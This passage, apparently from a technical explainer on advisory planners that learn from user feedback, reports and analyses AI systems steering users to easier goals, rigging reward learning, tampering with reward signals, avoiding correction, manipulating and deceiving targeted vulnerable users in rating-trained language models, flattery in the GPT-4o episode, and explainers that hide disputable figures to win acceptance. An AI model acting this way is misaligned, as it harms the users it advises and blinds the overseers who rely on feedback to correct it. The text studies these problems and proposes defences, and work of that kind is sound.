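A dishonest user can exploit revision to change the advice that other people receive. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, study an attacker who wants a learning system to adopt a policy of the attacker's choosing. The attacker changes the rewards or transitions that the system learns from, and tries to keep the changes small to avoid notice. If $M$ is the original model, $M'$ the altered one and $a^{\dagger}$ the action that the attacker wants in state $s$,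 the problem has roughly this form:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert M' - M \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q_{M'}(s,a^{\dagger}) \ge Q_{M'}(s,a) + \varepsilon$$

for every state and every other action. Replace $a^{\dagger}$ with an expert's preferred action and this is the designer's own problem of finding the smallest revision that satisfies the feedback constraints. Rakhsha and colleagues found that under mild conditions an attacker can make the system adopt any target policy. A designer who prefers small revisions gets no protection from that preference, because a careful attacker prefers them too.

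Dishonest users can be insiders. A technician who earns a commission on spare parts gains when repairs fail, and immediate replacement fails four times as often as replacement after a test. Chen, Cheng and their co-authors found that conflicting interests reduce the value of loan officers' decisions, which suggests that such motives already affect ordinary overrides.

The system should record who gave each piece of feedback, and should apply one user's preferences only to that user's advice unless somebody with authority over the shared model approves a wider change. If the system also requires outcome records before changing any probability, an attacker can't alter transition probabilities just by objecting, unless they can falsify the records.

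For shared rewards, the designer can limit any one person's influence, for example by using the median of the users' feedback instead of the average. Suppose nine technicians' answers imply a penalty of 2 points for a test, while the tenth's imply 50. The average is 6.8, well above the 4.5 at which the planner stops recommending the test on the first machine, while the median is still 2. However, the median also ignores a minority who are right, as the best tenth of the bail judges were, and it fails if most users collude. The designer should therefore investigate outlying feedback before discarding it.

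### Checking a revision before using it

Khan could compare his revised models with models he treated as true. Outside an experiment, nobody has the true model, so a designer needs other ways to check a revision.

Rerunning the revised model on cases where users accepted the original recommendation shows whether the revision spoils advice that was working. If the designer has already constrained the model to reproduce all of those recommendations, it will pass automatically, so it is better to hold some back. A failure should prompt a review rather than an automatic rejection of the revision, since people often accept advice after barely reading the explanation.

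Listing every recommendation that changes shows how much the revision affects. If 30 of a workshop's 200 machines fall between the old cut-off for testing (76.7%) and the new one (60%, based on a test cost of 4.5), one technician's rejection has changed the advice for all 30. An experienced colleague can review them in a few minutes. The Waterloo course planner has too many states to list, but a designer could run the old and new planners on past students' records and compare their advice.

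The designer should then explain the revised model to the person who objected. If the system has lowered the success rate of repairs made after a test to 0.733, the explanation should include that figure. A technician who only dislikes heavy equipment will reply that tested repairs work nine times out of ten and that the model has the wrong reason. This reply shows that the system recorded a preference as a fact, an error that replaying accepted recommendations might miss. Agreement is weaker evidence that the revision is right, because people also accept explanations of wrong advice, as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found with physicians. It helps to show the same explanation to a colleague who never objected.

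Finally, the designer should keep the old model and a record of which rejection led to each change, and compare the old and new models as outcomes arrive. Suppose the designer raised the success rate of immediate replacement from 0.6 to 0.767, and 12 of the next 20 replacements succeed. That result is about four times as probable with the old rate as with the new one, so the designer has good reason to restore the old rate.

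This comparison needs outcomes for both actions, but a revision that ends testing also ends the records of tested repairs. The car-parts retailer's experiment suggests that the designer can use the revised model for a random half of the machines and the old one for the rest. The planner then keeps recommending tests on the old model's half, and the log keeps recording how often a tested repair works. This is easier to justify than recommending actions just to see what happens, because there is already a reason to follow either model's advice.

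## When the planner can influence the feedback that sets its goals

Like a dishonest user, a planner can distort the feedback it learns from, because it chooses the recommendations, and often the explanations, that users respond to. If the learned reward function depends on those choices, the reward is influenceable, and the planner can score higher by steering users towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

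### How steering raises the score

Suppose each student who uses a course planner has one of two goals, and half of the students have each. Under reward A, the student wants to finish the degree on schedule. Under reward B, the student wants to prepare for a particular career. A plan that suits the student's goal is worth 10 points under A but only 6 under B, because few of the courses on offer fit the careers. A plan made for the wrong goal is worth 0. The planner recommends courses, explains them and infers the student's goal from the response. With a neutral explanation, every student responds according to their real goal, so the average is

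$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6 = 8$$

Now suppose the planner slants the explanation. It gives the pass rates and the remaining degree requirements, but leaves out what each course prepares the student for. Every sentence can be true. All the A students still respond as A students, but so do 60% of the B students, and the system learns A 80% of the time. Scored by the reward it has learned, the planner appears to earn

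$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 = 9.2$$

Scored by what the students really wanted, it earns

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 = 6.2$$

Each time the explanation steers a B student, the planner's score rises by 4 points and the student loses 6. The feedback doesn't show this loss, because the student accepted the plan.

Khan's planner has no such incentive because it chooses actions using a fixed model, a fixed rule generates the explanations, and any revision happens separately. The incentive appears when a single optimisation covers both learning the reward and acting on it. A designer can also introduce it by testing both explanations on a sample of students and keeping whichever scores higher under the learned rewards, which will be the slanted one.

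The incentive to steer also depends on how the rewards are scaled. If the designer rescales B so that its best plan is also worth 10 points, steering no longer raises the score. But the best available plan depends on the timetable, so the incentive returns when a popular career course closes.

### Rigging the learning process

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe reward learning as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given the complete history $h$ of actions and observations. They call the process unriggable if the average reward function it learns is the same whatever policy $\pi$ the system follows:

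$$\sum_h \Pr(h \mid \pi) \sum_R \Pr(R \mid h)\, R \quad \text{does not depend on } \pi$$

In the course example, the neutral explanation gives an average of $0.5A + 0.5B$ and the slanted one gives $0.8A + 0.2B$, so the process is riggable. Rescaling B removes the current incentive to rig it, but the process is still riggable.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stronger condition than an unriggable one. The correct reward depends only on facts about the world that the system can't change, and feedback only reveals those facts. Armstrong and colleagues show why unriggability isn't enough with the example of a program about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process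 is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program should swap the rewards and lose.

They tested these ideas on a small grid, where a program plays a child choosing between two careers. Collecting money is worth 10 points if the career is banker, and collecting a stethoscope is worth 1 if it is doctor. The program loses 0.1 points per move. It learns which career counts by walking to a parent and asking. The father is closer, but the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared an ordinary learner, which optimises whatever reward it learns, with a "counterfactual" learner, which optimises the reward it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

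| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its score by its own learned reward | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

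In the first case, the ordinary learner wastes moves asking a question whose answer it could already predict, because the banker's reward becomes official only when it gets the answer. In the second, asking would replace an even mix of the two rewards with the doctor's low one, so the learner avoids both parents. An advisory system with the same flaw would avoid showing its reasons to the users most likely to object.

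A riggable process can even lead a system to choose an action that loses points under every reward function it is considering. Suppose a child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother carries an extra one-point penalty under both the banker and doctor rewards. The child would still ask her, because that earns 9 points instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice after some relabelling of its reward functions.

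Their remedy uses a counterfactual to make any process uninfluenceable. They compare it to telling a system to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still write its own message, but that gives it no information about what the person would have written.

An uninfluenceable learning process has a serious drawback for a planner that people revise after rejecting its advice, because the designer must settle in advance what counts as asking people and whose answer counts. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". A designer who wants to keep accepting corrections therefore has to limit what the planner can gain by influencing those corrections.

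### Remedies for reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies the wider problem of a system that interferes with how its reward is produced. The system could alter the program that computes the reward or influence the feedback that trains that program. In the paper's example, a robot should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function wrongly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, but the robot can also step on two squares that directly change the value of rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learner makes rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both.

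One remedy is to have the planner evaluate all future outcomes with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by rewriting the reward later. But if it also predicts that a changed reward will change its later actions, it gains by preventing the change, so the robot in the example avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its current goals will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to seek or resist correction, and the robot ends up collecting diamonds.

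The second version suits a planner that people need to revise, but that planner doesn't protect the reward from accidental changes or prepare for what it might learn. In the course example, a planner with an even mix of the two goals would value the A plan at 5 and the B plan at 3. It would recommend the A plan to everyone and assign no value to asking students about their goals, so the designer would have to build the questions in.

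A second remedy is to treat feedback as evidence about a fixed reward that the system never observes directly. After the slanted explanation, 80 in 100 students respond as if they want A, but only 50 of those 80 do. A planner that allows for this estimates an average of $0.625 \times 10 = 6.25$ points for each of the 80 under the A plan, and 6 points for each of the other 20. Its overall estimate is 6.2, which is the true average, so it chooses the neutral explanation, which averages 8.

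This works only if the system knows how much the slant distorts the responses. It can't learn that from the responses alone, because nobody tells it which students really wanted B. The designer has to supply the figure, and Everitt and colleagues warn that the results are highly sensitive to it. If a planner learns from experience that slanted explanations produce more A responses but still takes every response at face value, its estimate goes back to 9.2. If the designer overestimates the distortion, the system may dismiss genuine corrections as distorted. A system that gains from better evidence may also collect it in undesirable ways, such as interrogating users.

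The counterfactual remedy doesn't need that figure if the system can predict what users would have said under a safe default policy. It can then ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made under the default. An advisory system could approximate the remedy by asking for the student's goal before showing any explanation, or by learning only from responses to a fixed, neutral explanation. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with robot scouts, the system learned more from people's answers after they had seen explanations, so goals stated beforehand may be less informative. A fixed explanation can't adapt to a student who doesn't understand it.

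A planner may also distort the information that reaches the reward function without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. A repair planner scored by the log could gain from recommending that technicians close a job before the machine has had time to fail again. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the planner's best estimate of the machine's condition instead of the log entry. For this to work, the designer must be able to interpret that estimate, and some observation must eventually show whether the repair worked.

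### When the user's goals really change

In the course example, the steered students still wanted B. An explanation might instead change what they want, and then the 9.2 would accurately measure their satisfaction afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to cover this case. The model has one reward function for each state of mind the person might be in, and its transition function includes the effect of the system's actions on that state of mind.

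They illustrate the problem with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, and later ones, which he judges as a believer, are worth 100 each. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them should convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that always uses his original preferences wouldn't show him conspiracy theories, but if it first met him as a believer, it would keep him one even if he later began to doubt. Retraining it from time to time may not help, because by then Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

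Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose judgement counts, and find a weakness in each:

| Objective | Which reward function judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one the person has at that step | Favours making the person easier to please |
| Final | The one the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The one the person has at the start | Locks in early preferences and may make the person unhappy later |
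| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve their goals, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | The current one, with any influence on its development forbidden | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | The current one, looking one step ahead | Still permits some influence, and makes the system less capable |
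| Privileged | One that the designer considers correct | Requires a value judgement, and can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may do worse than without the system | May allow only inaction |

Planning over a shorter period is only a partial solution. It rules out forms of influence that take many steps and makes slow ones less rewarding, but it also leads the planner to overlook delayed harms, such as the trust a reader loses after clicking on clickbait.

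The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, which requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that no other policy can beat on one reward function without doing worse on another.

The course example shows how much this depends on the baseline. Suppose a slanted explanation can turn a student who wants B into one who wants A, and that getting no advice is worth 0. Steering the student to the A plan then passes the test, because the plan is worth 10 under A and 0 under B, which is no worse than no advice. If a plan for the wrong goal were worth −10, neither plan would pass, and the system would have to give no advice even to a student who plainly wants B.

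Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics can describe good and bad influence. A student may give up a career goal because a slanted explanation left out the relevant courses, or because an accurate one showed that the career requires three more years of study. The change in reward is identical in both cases. The nine Waterloo students who changed their minds could have been influenced in either way, and finding out which would require checking whether the explanations left out anything they would have wanted to know.

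### Language models trained on user ratings

Evidence of this incentive outside small grids comes from experiments with language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception to win approval. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

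Targeting vulnerable users makes the problem hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from that group. The experiment used 2024 models and simulated users, so it shows that training on approval can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does so with real people.

A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become too flattering, and the company withdrew the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this behaviour, known as sycophancy, as tailoring answers to the quirks of the people who judge them instead of improving the answers.

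OpenAI says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

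OpenAI also relied partly on user ratings when it approved the update. Before a launch, it runs A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, including thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers found the model slightly "off", but the company went ahead because the A/B results were good. If users rate flattery highly during training, they will also do so in the test, so the testers' doubts were more independent evidence than the A/B results. An A/B test of the two course explanations would have the same fault if it scored them by the learned reward, which gives 9.2 to the slanted one and 8 to the neutral one.

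Training that favours well-rated answers can produce flattery without any planning, so the episode doesn't show that the model planned to change what its users wanted. The ratings may also be only part of the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this is a longer planning period. It should help where flattery eventually annoys people, as clickbait does, but may not where the influence lasts, because Bob the believer would report high satisfaction for years.

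### Explainers tuned for acceptance

An explanation system can learn from approval even if the planner whose plans it explains never changes. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, which uses a language model to explain plans that assign tasks to teams of robots and people. COMPASS treats the choice of explanation as a POMDP. The hidden state is the user's attention and understanding, which a separate predictor estimates imperfectly. The actions set the level of detail, the tone and the format, and the reward represents how likely the user is to accept the explanation.

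COMPASS estimates that likelihood for each type of user and each option from the numbers of past acceptances and rejections:

$$r = \frac{\text{accepted} + 1}{\text{accepted} + \text{rejected} + 2}$$

An option that suits the user's state of mind then earns $5 + 15\,r^{0.88}$ points, and a less suitable one earns less. In a demonstration scenario by Vázquez and colleagues, the counts for paragraph-style explanations shown to AI experts go from 29 acceptances and 8 rejections to 34 and 57. This lowers the value of a well-matched paragraph from about 16.9 to 11.3, and COMPASS switches to a step-by-step list. When the predictor later estimates that an expert is tired, COMPASS switches to a short set of bullet points.

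COMPASS revises a reward function and a transition function in response to users, but both belong to its model of the reader. Rejections change the reward function, and new predictions of attention and understanding change the transition function. Neither revision changes the planner, which COMPASS treats as a black box, or the costs and success rates in the plan. Vázquez and colleagues state that they adapt the presentation and do not change the planning process.

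This is a problem when a user objects to the plan itself. In the construction example, the planner uses a 95% success rate for one robot on a plumbing task. Suppose a site manager knows that the true rate is much lower and rejects the explanation for that reason. COMPASS adds one to the rejection count for the current level of detail, tone and format. After enough such rejections, it may present the same 95% in a different layout, but the planner's designer never learns that anyone disputed the figure.

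The effect could be worse than a lost message, because the level of detail determines what users can dispute. Suppose 100 technicians see an explanation and 20 of them know that one of its success rates is wrong. A full explanation shows the rate, so all 20 reject it, and 10 others reject it because it is too long. A short explanation omits the rate, so only 5 of the 20 notice a problem and reject it, and 5 others reject it for other reasons. Acceptance rises from 70% to 90%, so a system tuned for acceptance will choose the short version, and the designer will receive 5 valid objections instead of 20.

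Vázquez and colleagues didn't test for this. They asked 32 people to rate an explanation, then wrote a new one using the detail, tone and format that each person preferred. In the construction example, ratings of these three features rose more often than they fell among the 15 AI experts (21 rises and 10 falls) and the 13 non-experts (16 and 13). Among the four experts in finance and management, there were 3 rises and 7 falls, yet almost all of them gave a high score when asked whether the new explanation had helped them understand the plan. Four people are too few to support a conclusion, but their answers are a reminder that liking an explanation isn't the same as understanding it. The understanding scores were also the participants' own estimates, and nobody checked whether they could find a mistake in a plan.

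Adapting explanations to the reader could still help revision, because people can't usefully object to an explanation they haven't read. Many people in Spillner and colleagues' experiment barely looked at theirs. If a tired site manager would finish a list but skip a paragraph, the list may reveal more errors.

Kim and colleagues found that explanations can make people rely more on wrong answers as well as correct ones. Tuning a system for acceptance is therefore a problem, because both effects would register as improvements.

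Asking users one question about whether the explanation was clear and another about whether they agree with the plan would separate the two signals. The first answer can be used to adjust the layout, and the second can go to whoever maintains the planner. Flattery could still raise the clarity rating, since people may rate an explanation as clear because they like its conclusion. A better test is to plant a known error in some practice plans, such as a success rate that experienced users would recognise as wrong, and record who objects. In the example, with the full explanation, all 20 informed technicians would catch the error and 10 of the other 80 would object needlessly. With the short one, 5 of the 20 would catch it and 5 of the 80 would object needlessly. Subtracting the percentage of the 80 who object needlessly from the percentage of the 20 who catch the error gives the full explanation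 a score of 87.5 out of 100 and the short one about 19.
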